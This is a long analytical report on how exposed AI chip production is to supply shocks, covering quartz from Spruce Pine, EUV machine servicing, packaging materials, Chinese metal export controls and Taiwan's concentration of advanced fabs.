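China stopped exporting sulphuric acid on 1 May. This was less serious for South Korea than a ban on hydrogen fluoride would have been. Korean purifiers buy about 90% of their raw material from China as anhydrous hydrogen fluoride, which Chinese companies make with domestic sulphuric acid. The export halt may even have held down those companies' costs. But South Korea remained exposed to a further Chinese restriction, and more so because it had succeeded in replacing Japanese hydrogen fluoride after 2019.

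Borecraft expected the higher cost to reach Samsung and SK Hynix in late June or July. Zafar reported that Formosa Plastics in Taiwan had raised its prices for hydrofluoric acid and isopropanol, a cleaning liquid, by mid-July, and that more capacity was planned. A Korean company is building a plant in Ulsan that could meet half of the country's demand for anhydrous hydrogen fluoride. Production is due to start in the last quarter of 2026. The plant will still need fluorspar and sulphuric acid, so it will protect chipmakers against a Chinese export ban on hydrogen fluoride but not against a shortage of either raw material.

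### Could fabs use something else?

Production in South Korea is the most advanced alternative, though much of it belongs to Japanese companies. TOK completed a 101 billion won ($73 million) plant at Pyeongtaek in September 2026 (Cheng, 2026, *TOK completes KRW101 billion facility in South Korea*). TrendForce reports that TOK also plans to open a resist plant in 2030, which would raise its Korean capacity to three or four times the current level. Korean companies have taken over some of the steps between naphtha and resist, according to posts by the research firm SemiAnalysis that PulseAugur collected. Local plants would help against Japanese export controls or an earthquake in Japan, but not much in another naphtha shortage, because their solvents are also made from naphtha.

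Metal-oxide resists replace the polymer with small clusters of tin oxide. Inpria, the American company that developed the leading version, says they absorb EUV light about five times as well as conventional resists and withstand etching much better. But the fab has to remove every trace of the metal afterwards. LaPedus, in *The Latest News In Lithography*, writes that these resists have struggled to win much of the EUV market. Wider use would do little to diversify supply, because JSR bought Inpria in 2021. JSR's South Korean plant was due to begin mass production in 2026, and Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly plan to use the material on a few layers of their newest memory chips.

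Dry resist would change the supply chain more. The American equipment maker Lam Research developed a way to deposit a metal-oxide resist from vapour, which removes the need for a liquid solvent and wastes less material. Its manufacturing partners for the ingredients are Entegris and Gelest, both American, although Gelest belongs to Japan's Mitsubishi Chemical. Samsung was exploring dry resist for memory chips in 2024, according to DIGITIMES. A fab would need new machines and a long time to learn to get good yields, so it couldn't switch during a crisis. Lam's process is also for EUV layers, so the fab would still need liquid resist for the many coarser layers of a leading-edge chip.

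## How much depends on the quartz of Spruce Pine?

Crystal growers melt the silicon for chips in quartz crucibles, and most of the natural quartz pure enough for these crucibles comes from two companies near Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped both companies in September 2024, one for two weeks and the other for somewhat longer, with no visible effect on wafer supply. Losing them permanently would be far more serious, but crystal growers could probably keep working for about a year, and they could afford substitutes too expensive for most other users.

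### Why the crucible has to be so pure

In the Czochralski process, the standard way to grow silicon for chips, molten silicon freezes onto a seed crystal in the same atomic pattern. The melt also dissolves some of the quartz crucible that holds it. If it dissolves the inner millimetre of a large crucible holding 300 kilograms of silicon, about 3 kilograms of quartz end up in the melt. If that quartz contains 10 parts per million of impurities, it adds about 0.1 parts per million to the silicon. Growers start with silicon that is at least 99.9999999% pure, so this would increase its impurities about a hundredfold.

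Iron and copper impurities make transistors leak current, while boron and aluminium change how well the silicon conducts. Sodium and potassium make the crucible's glassy wall crystallise, and flakes of the wall can drift to the growing silicon crystal and disrupt its atomic pattern. The grower then has to remelt the crystal or scrap part of it. Crucibles crack as they cool, so each one lasts for a single run.

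Only the inner surface of the crucible touches the melt, so manufacturers make the inner and outer layers of the wall differently. The patent *Quartz glass crucible for pulling up silicon single crystal* describes a clear, pore-free inner layer and an opaque, porous outer layer. Bubbles in the inner layer would burst as the wall dissolved, but in the outer layer they help spread heat evenly.

Some chip crucibles have an inner layer of synthetic silica instead of Spruce Pine quartz. Momentive Technologies' *Quartz Crucibles*, a manufacturer's catalogue page, lists crucibles with and without a synthetic inner layer. Accounts of Spruce Pine often treat solar and chip crucibles as the same product. Bloomberg's *Chip Firms Watching Quartz Supply After Hurricane Shut Mines* (2024), for example, cites Jenny Chase, a solar analyst at the research firm BloombergNEF, as saying that Spruce Pine quartz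 goes into the inner layer.

Chips also need much less quartz than solar cells do. SEMI (2026), a chip industry trade body, counted 12,973 million square inches of chip wafers shipped in 2025, which would weigh about 15,000 tonnes. If growing, sawing and polishing waste half the silicon, crystal growers melt about 30,000 tonnes a year. A crucible that holds 300 kilograms of silicon weighs roughly 50 kilograms, so growers would use about 100,000 crucibles a year, or 5,000 tonnes of quartz. This estimate could be wrong by a factor of two. Solar demand was 65,000 tonnes in 2023, according to *How has HPQ demand and supply emerged as a hot topic* (Chen, Thomas and Johnson), an analysis by the commodity research firm CRU.

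### Where the purity comes from

The American Ceramic Society's *Strategic silica sourcing* traces the deposit to the formation of the supercontinent Pangaea roughly 350 million years ago, which pushed the rock up to 15 miles underground. The rock melted there with almost no water present to bring in impurities, then cooled over about 100 million years into large, orderly quartz crystals.

Producers purify quartz by crushing the rock, separating the quartz from feldspar and mica, and treating it with chemicals and heat. This removes other minerals and surface dirt, but few of the aluminium or titanium atoms that replaced silicon inside the crystal as it formed, so the quartz needs to have few of them from the start.

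The US Geological Survey summary *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* (Goodin, 2026) defines high-purity quartz as having less than 100 parts per million of impurities. Spruce Pine's best material has less than 10.

### How much of the world's supply is it?

Most published figures put Spruce Pine's share of high-purity quartz between 70% and 90%, and few come with an explanation. Duffy and Gallagher (2024), in *Devastation from Hurricane Helene could bring semiconductor chipmaking to a halt*, give 80% to 90% but add that the exact amount is proprietary and unknown. The American Ceramic Society's article gives 70% to 90% without a source, and S&P Global's *Hurricane Helene* gives over 70%. BloombergNEF's figure of more than 80% at least comes from analysts who study the market.

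Goodin gives no world share because the Geological Survey has no world production data. American output is also uncertain. Goodin puts it at 200,000 tonnes in 2024, rounded to the nearest 100,000 to protect company secrets, whereas Chase put Spruce Pine's output at about 20,000 tonnes. Chase probably counted only the purest grades.

CRU, whose estimate is the most clearly defined, put the combined share of three companies at about 85% of shipments in 2023. Two of them, Belgium's Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, which has French and Norwegian owners, mine at Spruce Pine. The third is China's Pacific Quartz. If Pacific Quartz had at least a tenth of the market, Spruce Pine's share was no more than 75%.

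Spruce Pine probably supplies more than 90% of the natural quartz pure enough for chip crucibles. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese quartz approved for semiconductor equipment and DRAM manufacturing* names only one other supplier, Russian Quartz, which can produce modest volumes. None of these sources gives separate shares for the two American producers, although Sibelco is the larger. The quartz is not strictly a single-source input, because buyers can choose between the two, but one flood can stop both.

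### What happened after Hurricane Helene

Both companies shut down on 26 September 2024, before the storm arrived. Floods then cut off roads, power and phone service around the town. Duffy and Gallagher reported that some chipmakers might have several weeks' supply and that a longer stoppage would probably cause shortages. Hunterbrook, a publisher tied to a hedge fund, repeated a remark from Ed Conway's book *Material World* that contaminating the two mines could end world chip production within six months.

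The damage turned out to be light. The Quartz Corp (2024) said on 2 October that its damage was mostly confined to ancillary units. Two days later Sibelco reported minor damage and no loss of finished stock, according to Mining Weekly's *North Carolina quartz mine owner says Helene damage was minimal*, but it still needed power. Sibelco restarted production on 10 October, as ABC News' *North Carolina maker of high-purity quartz back operating post-Helene* reported, two weeks after stopping. The Quartz Corp restarted later and more gradually, and expected to return to normal within weeks.

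Stocks covered the gap, and most of them were held far upstream of the fabs. The Quartz Corp kept finished product as well as raw quartz in Norway, where it purifies the quartz. GlobalWafers, a large Taiwanese wafer maker, told Bloomberg that its crucible suppliers had enough inventory. Chen and colleagues conclude that there were no acute market problems, partly because companies in such a concentrated market keep relatively high stocks.

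Wafer prices and output didn't react either. Shipments rose 5.9% in the third quarter of 2024 (SEMI, 2024), but the mines stopped only in its last five days, so 2025 is a better guide. Shipments rose 5.8% that year. A quartz shortage would have pushed prices up, but the average price, calculated as revenue divided by area, fell from 94 cents per square inch in 2024 (SEMI, *Worldwide Silicon Wafer Shipments and Revenue Start Recovery in Late 2024*, 2025) to 88 cents in 2025.

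But the storm was an easy test, because overcapacity in China's solar industry had already made quartz prices collapse and wafer inventories were high. The solar boom a few years earlier was a harder test of whether crystal growers could get quartz when it was scarce. Solar demand for high-purity quartz rose from 28,000 tonnes in 2021 to 65,000 in 2023, and average prices more than doubled to over $20 per kilogram. Chip wafer shipments still rose 4% in 2022, then fell in 2023, when the whole chip industry was in a downturn.

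### Could anything replace it?

The American Ceramic Society's article predicts that advanced chip production would halt within months if Spruce Pine stopped shipping. Others expect recovery to take longer than stocks would last. TechSpot's *Two mines in North Carolina are the world's only producer* quotes a prediction that major disruption would last a few years while substitutes were scaled up. According to TechInsights' *Hurricane Helene Disrupts Access to the World's most Critical Quartz Mine*, deposits in Africa, Brazil and Russia don't match Spruce Pine's.

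Synthetic silica is the best answer to these claims, because crucible makers already use it. Chemical companies make it from purified silicon compounds, so they don't need a special mine. But new plants take a long time to build. In December 2024, Mitsubishi Chemical announced a 35% expansion of its synthetic silica capacity (Indian Chemical News, *Mitsubishi Chemical Group expands production capacity of synthetic silica powder*, 2024), but the new equipment won't start until September 2028. A company could build faster in an emergency, though probably not in a few months.

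Synthetic silica can also contain hydroxyl groups, pairs of oxygen and hydrogen atoms that make the glass softer when hot. An older patent, *Manufacture of quartz glass crucible*, limits them to 170 parts per million and uses natural quartz for the body of the crucible. The body doesn't touch the melt, so a synthetic inner layer would let crucible makers use lower-purity natural quartz behind it. They might also make the purest layer thinner. Another patent, *Multilayer structured quartz glass crucible and method for producing the same*, allows a layer from half a millimetre thick to 70% of the wall's thickness. A thinner layer would make the supply last longer, but the melt would wear through it sooner, so growers might have to shorten their runs.

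Chipmakers could afford much more expensive quartz. Cultured quartz, which manufacturers grow mainly for timing devices, costs about $200 per kilogram. Goodin says it could replace high-purity quartz, which cost at most $12 per kilogram in 2025, but seldom does because of the price. The quartz for a 50-kilogram crucible made entirely from cultured crystals would cost $10,000. If the crucible yielded 1,200 wafers, that would add about $8 to the cost of a bare wafer, which is around $100. A finished leading-edge wafer sells for more than $10,000. Volume is the bigger obstacle, because the United States imported only about 70 tonnes of cultured quartz in 2025.

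New mines are a slower option. In April 2025 China announced more than 35 million tonnes of high-purity quartz reserves in Henan and Xinjiang, and Bela (2026), in *Tibet quartz discovery boosts China's self-sufficiency push for hi-tech materials*, reported a further find in Tibet. In early tests, quartz from the first two deposits reached 99.995% to 99.998% purity, so it had at least two to five times as many impurities as Spruce Pine's best. It might be pure enough for the outer layers of crucibles. By September 2026 Pacific Quartz was supplying tubes and other parts for chipmaking machines, according to Tom's Hardware, but not quartz for chip crucibles. The same month, Yicai Global's *China's Grandit Jumps on USD164 Million Plan* (2026) reported another Chinese investment in chip-grade quartz. Chen and colleagues expect newcomers to struggle with the long time it takes to develop a mine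 and qualify its quartz.

### How long could chipmakers manage without it?

No public figure exists for total stocks along the supply chain, so any answer depends on a guess. The table uses assumed figures of 20,000 tonnes a year for Spruce Pine's output and 5,000 for the amount that chip crucibles need. The last column shows the case where synthetic inner layers, thinner walls and other deposits halve the need for Spruce Pine quartz in chip crucibles.

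| Stocks, in months of Spruce Pine output | Shared with other users as usual | All reserved for chips | All reserved for chips, with need halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 month | 4 months | 8 months |
| 3 | 3 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 6 | 6 months | 24 months | 48 months |

Three months of stock seems a reasonable guess, since it includes quartz in transit, in Norway and at crucible factories. Companies that grow crystals for chips wouldn't get all of it, because some would be in Chinese solar factories or already made into crucibles of the wrong size. If they got half, it would last them six months, or a year if they also halved the amount they need. Because of production time, deliveries of AI accelerators would hold up for about half a year after that. Conway's figure of six months is therefore plausible only if almost nobody adapts.

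If new synthetic capacity took two years to build, wafer production would still fall in the meantime, but not to zero. The wafers shipped in 2025 had the same total area as about 118 million 300-millimetre wafers. TSMC shipped 10.1 million in 2019, so even a quarter of normal world production would have covered its needs almost three times over. Makers of cheap chips would probably lose the most. But leading-edge fabs have the strictest limits on impurities and would have to qualify wafers grown in the new crucibles.

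### An export ban is more plausible than an attack

A foreign military strike on North Carolina would mean a war between major powers, which would raise more urgent concerns than quartz. Saboteurs could more easily damage the power supply or a purification plant, but they would have to hit several sites to stop production for long, since Sibelco alone has two ore bodies, two mineral processing plants and two chemical plants.

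The United States could, however, stop exports itself. The American Ceramic Society's article calls the quartz an "ace in the hole" and blames China's failure to make advanced chip-grade silicon at scale on its lack of a Spruce Pine of its own. That explanation is weak, because Chinese companies have been able to buy American quartz. *When the Chips Are Down*, by the consultancy BRG, is more cautious. It describes the quartz as a real source of leverage, but a weaker one than China's hold on rare earths, which affect far more industries. It also points out that the supply chain runs through private companies, allied owners and foreign customers, so Washington has no single point at which to cut it off.

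A ban on sales of Spruce Pine quartz to China would hurt the Chinese solar industry first. Chinese chipmakers could still import finished wafers from Japan, Taiwan or Germany unless Washington also restricted wafers grown in crucibles of American quartz. The ban would also have to cover The Quartz Corp's plant in Norway. It would give China another reason to develop its own deposits and synthetic silica.

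A ban on exports to every country would be far more damaging, but Washington has little reason to impose one because it would cut off the wafer makers that supply TSMC, and therefore Nvidia. If Washington banned sales only to China, the main risk to AI chips made elsewhere would be Chinese retaliation, such as tighter controls on gallium.

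## Which tools, packaging materials and metals are hardest to replace?

The spare parts and service that keep ASML's EUV machines running are probably the hardest of these inputs to replace, followed by the insulating film and glass cloth in chip packages. One company supplies most or all of each, and completely losing the supply of any one would reduce AI chip production within months. China's export controls on metals have hurt carmakers and defence companies more than AI companies, because AI hardware needs only small amounts of most of these metals. Packaging materials ran short in 2026 mainly because of demand for AI chips, not war or trade disputes.

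### EUV machines and the parts that wear out

The laser in an EUV machine, which hits about 50,000 droplets of tin a second, comes from the German company Trumpf. Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machine has to steer it with mirrors in a vacuum. Another German company, Zeiss, makes the mirrors. Each one reflects at most about 70% of the light, so at most about 2.8% (0.7¹⁰) remains after ten mirrors. If each mirror reflected 69%, the wafer would get 13% less light and the machine would work more slowly, so a rival to Zeiss would have to match its quality almost exactly. A blog post on longform.social quotes ASML's warning that it would be "materially unable to conduct its business" if Zeiss couldn't maintain or expand production.

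A competitor would need many years to replace ASML, which took about two decades to develop EUV machines for volume production. Standard machines cost €170 million to €200 million each, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*, and memory chip makers now need them too. ASML could build about 65 standard machines in 2026 and planned to increase that capacity by 30% for 2027 (ASML, 2026). By October 2026, customers wanted more machines than it planned to build in either 2027 or 2028, according to *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026).

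Chip production would grow more slowly if deliveries of new EUV machines stopped, but it would fall if existing machines could no longer be serviced. Suppose that fabs run 300 EUV machines and expect 65 more within a year. If deliveries stop, they will still have 300 at the end of the year, 18% fewer than planned. If instead spare parts and engineers stop arriving, and 2% of the working machines break down each month and stay broken, only about 235 of the original 300 will be working after a year, a drop of 22%. If deliveries stop as well, fabs will have 36% fewer working machines than planned.

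The 2% is only an illustration, but EUV machines need frequent maintenance. For example, tin from the droplets dirties the mirror that collects the light, and the droplet generators wear out. Service and upgrades brought in €2.8 billion of ASML's €9.3 billion in sales in the second quarter of 2026. Fabs could take parts from some machines to keep others running and reserve the working machines for AI chips, which would slow the decline but not stop it.

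In January 2022, a fire at ASML's Berlin factory disrupted production of the clamps that hold wafers in EUV machines, but the company avoided a significant loss of output that year. A larger accident would be harder to absorb. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* warns that production capacity may not be available after a major disruption, and that expansion depends on suppliers' investment, permits and recruitment.

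Other chipmaking tools have slightly more suppliers. Nikon competes with ASML in the most advanced deep ultraviolet scanners, though it had only 9% of that market in Lin's figures from about 2021. Two Japanese companies, Screen and Tokyo Electron, sold 96% of the machines that coat wafers with resist for advanced lithography. But a fab usually can't repair one company's machine with another's parts, so it often has only one source of spare parts even if more than one company makes that type of machine.

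### Mask blanks

The blank for an EUV photomask is a mirror on a plate of glass that hardly expands when heated. Production of advanced masks is split between Japan (53%), the United States (40%) and Taiwan (7%), according to Lin. But mask makers get nearly all their EUV blanks from Hoya and AGC in Japan.

A cut in the supply of mask blanks would delay new chip designs first. Fabs can keep printing existing designs with the masks they have, and need new blanks only to replace damaged masks or make extra copies for large orders. A new accelerator needs a new set of masks, so its launch would have to wait while the previous generation stayed in production. A new supplier would probably need at least two years to make blanks with few enough defects, but blanks are small and valuable, so stockpiling them is practical.

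### Film and glass cloth for chip packages

AI chips need more and more build-up film because their substrates keep growing. *'Insulating Film' Emerges as a New Bottleneck for AI Chips* (Song, 2026) cites a calculation by the brokerage Meritz Securities that a panel 515 millimetres square yields 270 substrates of 830 square millimetres, but only 20 substrates of 10,000 square millimetres. The larger substrate has 12 times the area but uses 13.5 times as much of the panel, because more of the panel is wasted. Larger substrates also tend to have more layers, each of which needs film. Nvidia's Feynman chips, due in 2028, may need substrates three to five times as large as those of 2026.

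Reports conflict on how much more film Ajinomoto can make. In June 2026 its chief executive, Shigeo Nakamura, said existing capacity would cover the company's forecast demand until 2030, according to DIGITIMES's *味之素看好ABF需求至2030年 AI需求引爆擴產不輕言漲價* (2026). In August Song reported that the production lines were practically full and that Ajinomoto was prioritizing AI and other high-specification products. According to Quartr's *Ajinomoto (2802) Investor update summary* (2026), Ajinomoto can raise output by moving from one shift to several. This may explain the difference, since the lines could be full only during current working hours.

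Spare capacity also determines how quickly a supplier can recover from an accident:

catch-up time = production lost / spare capacity

A plant that loses one month's output needs 20 months to make up the loss if it can then produce 5% more than usual, but only two if extra shifts let it produce 50% more. Building a new plant takes much longer. Ajinomoto makes film at Kawasaki and in Gunma, and its next plant, in Gifu, will open in 2032, according to TrendForce's *Ajinomoto Boosts Chip Materials Business With ¥1.2B Land Buy for 2032 Plant* (2026). One fire is unlikely to stop both existing sites, but a large earthquake might, because they are within about 150 kilometres of each other. Substrate makers can't stockpile years' worth of the film, because it is a partly cured resin that needs cold storage and ages within months.

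The shortage of glass cloth was at least as serious. Silicon expands by about 3 parts per million per °C, and a typical circuit board by about 15. When soldering heats a 50-millimetre length of each by 200 °C, the board grows 0.12 millimetres more than the silicon, roughly the distance between neighbouring solder joints. Nittobo's low-expansion T-Glass expands about half as much as ordinary glass and keeps large substrates flatter. The company has more than 90% of the world market, according to 小島 (2026), in *〈基板向けガラスクロス〉独走する日東紡､当初の5G向け拡大は目算外れるも､生産能力増強がAI需要で大当たり*. It had added capacity for a 5G equipment boom that fell short of its forecasts, and AI customers then took up that capacity.

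Nittobo plans to make 3.6 times as much T-Glass in fiscal 2029 as in fiscal 2025, or about 38% more each year, according to *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan* (Li, 2026). In *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027*, Wang (2026) expected the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. Nippon Electric Glass will start mass-producing glass fibre for AI servers in 2027, and Taiwan Glass, Nan Ya and Fulltech are also expanding into advanced cloth. The Taiwanese companies still have to improve their yields and pass customers' tests, according to DIGITIMES's *AI驅動高階玻纖布需求 帶動台日業者擴產與第二梯隊供應商布局* (2026). Looms may also limit expansion. DIGITIMES's *市佔率超過9成 豐田織布機華麗轉身成AI擴產瓶頸？* (2026) suggests that it depends on Toyota looms, which have over 90% of their market.

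HBM stacks need specialised bonding materials. SK Hynix fills the gaps between memory chips with a liquid moulding compound, reportedly from the Japanese company Namics. Samsung and Micron press an adhesive film between the chips instead, and another Japanese company, Resonac, is a leading supplier of that film. Each memory maker has built its production process around its material, so switching would take much longer than placing a new order. But losing one of these suppliers wouldn't necessarily stop all HBM production, because the two methods use different materials.

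### Which shortages did demand cause?

Suppliers usually deliver more than before in a shortage caused by demand, and less in one caused by a war or export ban. By this test, film, glass cloth and EUV machines were all short in 2026 because of demand. Sales at Ajinomoto's electronic materials business, for example, rose 31% in the year to March, although higher prices and a shift to more expensive products may explain part of that. *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills* (Wang, 2026) reports that Nvidia, AMD and the large cloud companies have reserved substrate capacity through 2028. These shortages aren't compute shocks in themselves, but they slow the growth of AI computing and leave less spare capacity to make up for an accident or a war.

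It is harder to tell why Ajinomoto reportedly cut deliveries to China by 30%. China makes less than 5% of the film it needs. James linked the cut to Beijing's curbs on rare earths, but it could have been ordinary rationing, because giving priority to the most advanced products would also have reduced deliveries to many Chinese customers.

Conflict may have contributed more to a shortage further upstream, in bisphenol-A, a raw material for epoxy resins. Japan imported 61% more of it in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, which S&P Global's *Bisphenol-A imports rise 61% on year in H1* (2026) attributes to shortages of domestic supply. Manufacturers make bisphenol-A from chemicals that largely come from naphtha, so the closure of the Strait of Hormuz is a plausible cause, but Japanese plant closures for commercial reasons would have had the same effect. South Korea more than doubled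 its shipments to Japan, which suggests that buyers could replace at least some of the lost supply.

### The 1993 explosion at Sumitomo Chemical

The best-known accident in the supply of packaging materials was an explosion on 4 July 1993 that stopped production at Sumitomo Chemical's plant in Niihama, Japan. The plant made about 60% of the world's supply of the epoxy resin that protects finished chips. Spot prices for memory roughly doubled within weeks, even though the resin was a tiny part of a chip's cost.

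Memory production didn't collapse as feared. Packaging companies had resin in stock, other resin makers increased output with Sumitomo's help, and Sumitomo resumed production later that year. Much of the price rise came from buyers rushing to secure chips ahead of an expected shortage. Large computer makers with long-term contracts were less exposed than companies that bought on the spot market.

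Replacing Ajinomoto would be much harder. In 1993 Sumitomo's competitors had about 40% of the market, so they would have had to produce two and a half times as much to replace it completely. Ajinomoto's competitors have less than 5%, so they would need to produce at least 20 times as much. Nittobo's competitors would need to produce at least ten times as much.

### China's export controls since 2023

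China has restricted metal exports in stages, beginning with gallium and germanium in 2023. It has since suspended some of its later, stricter measures, but most licensing requirements remain.

| Measure began or announced | What China restricted | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Gallium and germanium exports need licences | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | Suspended since November 2025, now until 27 January 2027 |
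| December 2024 | Ban on dual-use exports to the US military | In force |
| February 2025 | Tungsten products and indium phosphide need licences | In force |
| April 2025 | Seven rare earths need licences | In force |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, processing technology and some foreign goods with Chinese rare earths | Suspended since November 2025, now until 10 January 2027 |
| January 2026 | Ban on dual-use exports to the Japanese military | In force |

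China's suspension of its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to end on 27 November 2026, and China extended it by only two months, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The ban on sales to the US military has stayed in force throughout, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

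China's October 2025 export rules were the most direct threat to AI chips. They would have required case-by-case approval to export certain rare earths for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, which includes every leading-edge chip. Beijing suspended the rules after a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, before most had taken effect. In November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months while the two governments negotiated a lasting trade deal, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April 2025 licensing rules for dysprosium, terbium and five other rare earths still apply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

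Import barriers can also raise chipmakers' costs. *Japan cries foul as China slaps 99.2% import duty on key chemical* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that in September 2026 China imposed deposits of up to 99.2% on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas for depositing silicon films. Fabs in China would bear most of that cost, whereas export controls affect fabs elsewhere.

### How much have the controls affected AI hardware?

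Within weeks of the April 2025 licensing rules, carmakers ran short of parts with rare earth magnets. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift model. Defence companies face a more lasting problem because they use gallium in radar and germanium in night-vision equipment, and China still bans sales to the US military. No similar stoppage at a maker of AI accelerators has become public, but higher costs and small delays could have gone unreported.

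Differences in how much metal each industry needs help explain the contrast. The newest transistors require thin layers of silicon and germanium. If these layers total 30 nanometres and are a quarter germanium, a 300-millimetre wafer needs about 3 milligrams of the metal. Even if fabs wasted 95% of their germanium, 10 million wafers would take only about 600 kilograms, or 0.3% of the roughly 200 tonnes the world refines each year. Optical fibre uses much more. Gallium nitride power chips also use little gallium, with less than a gram in each 200-millimetre wafer.

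Chipmaking uses a larger share of the world's tungsten. By 赵's estimate, the tungsten hexafluoride produced each year contains about 5,300 tonnes of tungsten, or 6% to 7% of what is mined. China controls nearly 80% of world supply, according to CTech's *The AI revolution has a supply chain problem*, so tungsten from other countries would cover chipmakers' needs about three times over, and chipmakers could outbid most makers of cutting tools for it. The more serious risk is that too few plants outside China can turn tungsten into hexafluoride gas of the required purity.

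Rare earths affect AI hardware mostly through chipmaking tools and data centres. Data centres use rare-earth magnets in cooling fans and hard disks, and chipmaking tools use them in precise motors. Fabs also use yttrium, one of the seven rare earths under licence since April 2025, to protect the walls of etching chambers from plasma. A long shortage would therefore make maintenance harder before it stopped chip production. A fab could run worn chamber parts for longer, but more particles would fall on its wafers.

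The controls have probably affected AI hardware most through indium phosphide. Lasers made from it send data through the fibre links between AI servers, and the fastest long links have no easy substitute for it. AXT, an American company that makes indium phosphide wafers in Beijing, missed sales in 2025 because Chinese export permits came slowly. Borecraft's *Asia supply chain digest, Aug 26, 2026* (2026), which is AI-written and therefore weak evidence, describes the material as the limit on the supply of AI optics. Demand for these lasers was also growing fast, so the licensing rules can't explain the whole shortage.

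### Ranking the inputs

The table ranks the inputs by how soon and how deeply AI chip production, or the installation of AI servers, would fall below its current level. It assumes that the usual supplier, or China in the case of metals, stops supplying entirely. Companies rarely publish their inventories, so most of the timings are rough estimates.

| Rank | Input | Survival time | Recovery time | What a cut would stop first |
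|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EUV parts and service | Weeks to months | Many years | Existing production of advanced processors and memory |
| 2 | Build-up film | 1–3 months | 2–4 years | Packaging of AI processors |
| 3 | Low-expansion glass cloth | 1–3 months | 1–3 years | The largest substrates |
| 4 | HBM bonding materials | A few months | 1–2 years | HBM from some memory makers |
| 5 | Indium phosphide | A few months | 1–2 years | Fast optical links |
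| 6 | EUV mask blanks | Several months | At least 2 years | New chip designs |
| 7 | New EUV machines | No immediate loss | Many years | Expansion of fabs |
| 8 | Tungsten | Several months | 1–2 years | Metal connections in chips |
| 9 | Rare earths | Months to a year | Several years | Maintenance and cooling equipment |
| 10 | Gallium and germanium | Months to years | 1–3 years | Some power and optical parts |

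The relative ranking of film and glass cloth is uncertain. Ajinomoto has the larger market share and its film has a shorter shelf life, but glass cloth was probably scarcer in 2026, so substrate makers may have had less of it in stock. New suppliers should make glass cloth easier to replace from 2027 onwards. New EUV machines would rank much higher if the comparison were with planned growth, because AI companies are counting on chip production to keep rising.

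The ranking also does not account for how likely each loss is. China has already restricted every metal in the table, whereas an attack on ASML or Zeiss would probably mean a war in western Europe. Film, glass cloth, HBM bonding materials and mask blanks all come mainly from Japan, so one earthquake, blockade or war could interrupt several at once.

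## What would a war over Taiwan remove?

A war over Taiwan could halt the production of nearly all advanced AI chips outside China, and recovery would probably take years. When chipmakers lost helium or neon supplies, their fabs, staff and power supply stayed intact, but a war could remove fabs, packaging plants, engineers, shipping and electricity at the same time. Helium stockpiles can't keep a fab running without power. In a blockade, imported natural gas, which generates half of Taiwan's electricity, would probably run short first.

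### How much of the supply is in Taiwan?

AI hardware depends on Taiwan most for packaging. TSMC packages AI processors with a method called CoWoS, and all its CoWoS capacity is in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout chips built in America*. Its American fabs therefore send their chips there for packaging. In July 2026, the first Nvidia GB300 processors made in Arizona still had to be flown to Taiwan, as Saleem reported in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (2026).

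Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced wafers vary depending on whether they measure capacity, production or sales. *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* (Van Gerven) and *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030* (I-Connect007) report TrendForce's capacity figures. TrendForce also cites the consultancy BCG on production. Focus Taiwan, the English service of Taiwan's Central News Agency, gives TSMC's share of sales, which includes sales from its fabs abroad.

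| What the figure measures | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's share of TSMC's CoWoS capacity (Tom's Hardware) | 100% | 2026 |
| Taiwan's share of capacity for processes that use EUV (van Gerven) | 80% | About 2023 |
| Taiwan's share of capacity at 16/14 nanometres and below (van Gerven) | 68% | About 2023 |
| Taiwan's share of chips below 10 nanometres (BCG, in TrendForce) | 69% | 2022 |
| TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking (Focus Taiwan) | 70.4% | Late 2025 |
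| Taiwan's share of advanced capacity (I-Connect007) | 58% | Forecast for 2030 |

AI chips depend on Taiwan more than these averages suggest, because Samsung and Intel use much of their advanced capacity for phones and PCs. In April 2026, the Taipei Times described a report that found nearly all the world's AI computing power depended on TSMC. Chips from China's Huawei made up only a small share.

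Wafers would be easier to replace than packaging. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its 3- to 5-nanometre logic chips. If fabs outside Taiwan had a tenth of the world's wafer capacity for those logic chips and made only AI chips, they could have matched about 80% of the four companies' 2025 volume. They could meet a smaller share of demand now, because AI demand has grown quickly since. Phone and PC makers would have to give up their share of that capacity, and the wafers would be of little use without somewhere to package them.

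### What could fabs elsewhere make?

TSMC's first Arizona fab makes 4-nanometre chips and was increasing production in July 2026 (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). In October, TSMC brought forward 3-nanometre production at its second Arizona fab to the third quarter of 2027, according to a Chinese transcript of its earnings call (华尔街见闻, *台积电法说会*, 2026). Chen reports that machines will start arriving at the third fab in September 2027. If that fab takes as long as the second to go from receiving machines to starting production, it will start in mid-2028. TSMC broke ground on a fifth fab on 4 December 2026 but has given no production date for it (GeekRadar, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*, 2026).

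| Producer | Late 2026 | By the end of 2028, if plans hold | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC in Arizona | 4-nanometre chips | 3-nanometre chips, and probably a third fab | Packaging |
| TSMC in Japan | Older chips | 3-nanometre chips from 2028 | Packaging |
| Samsung | 2-nanometre phone chips, HBM | More 2-nanometre chips, some from Texas | Most AI designs are for TSMC's processes |
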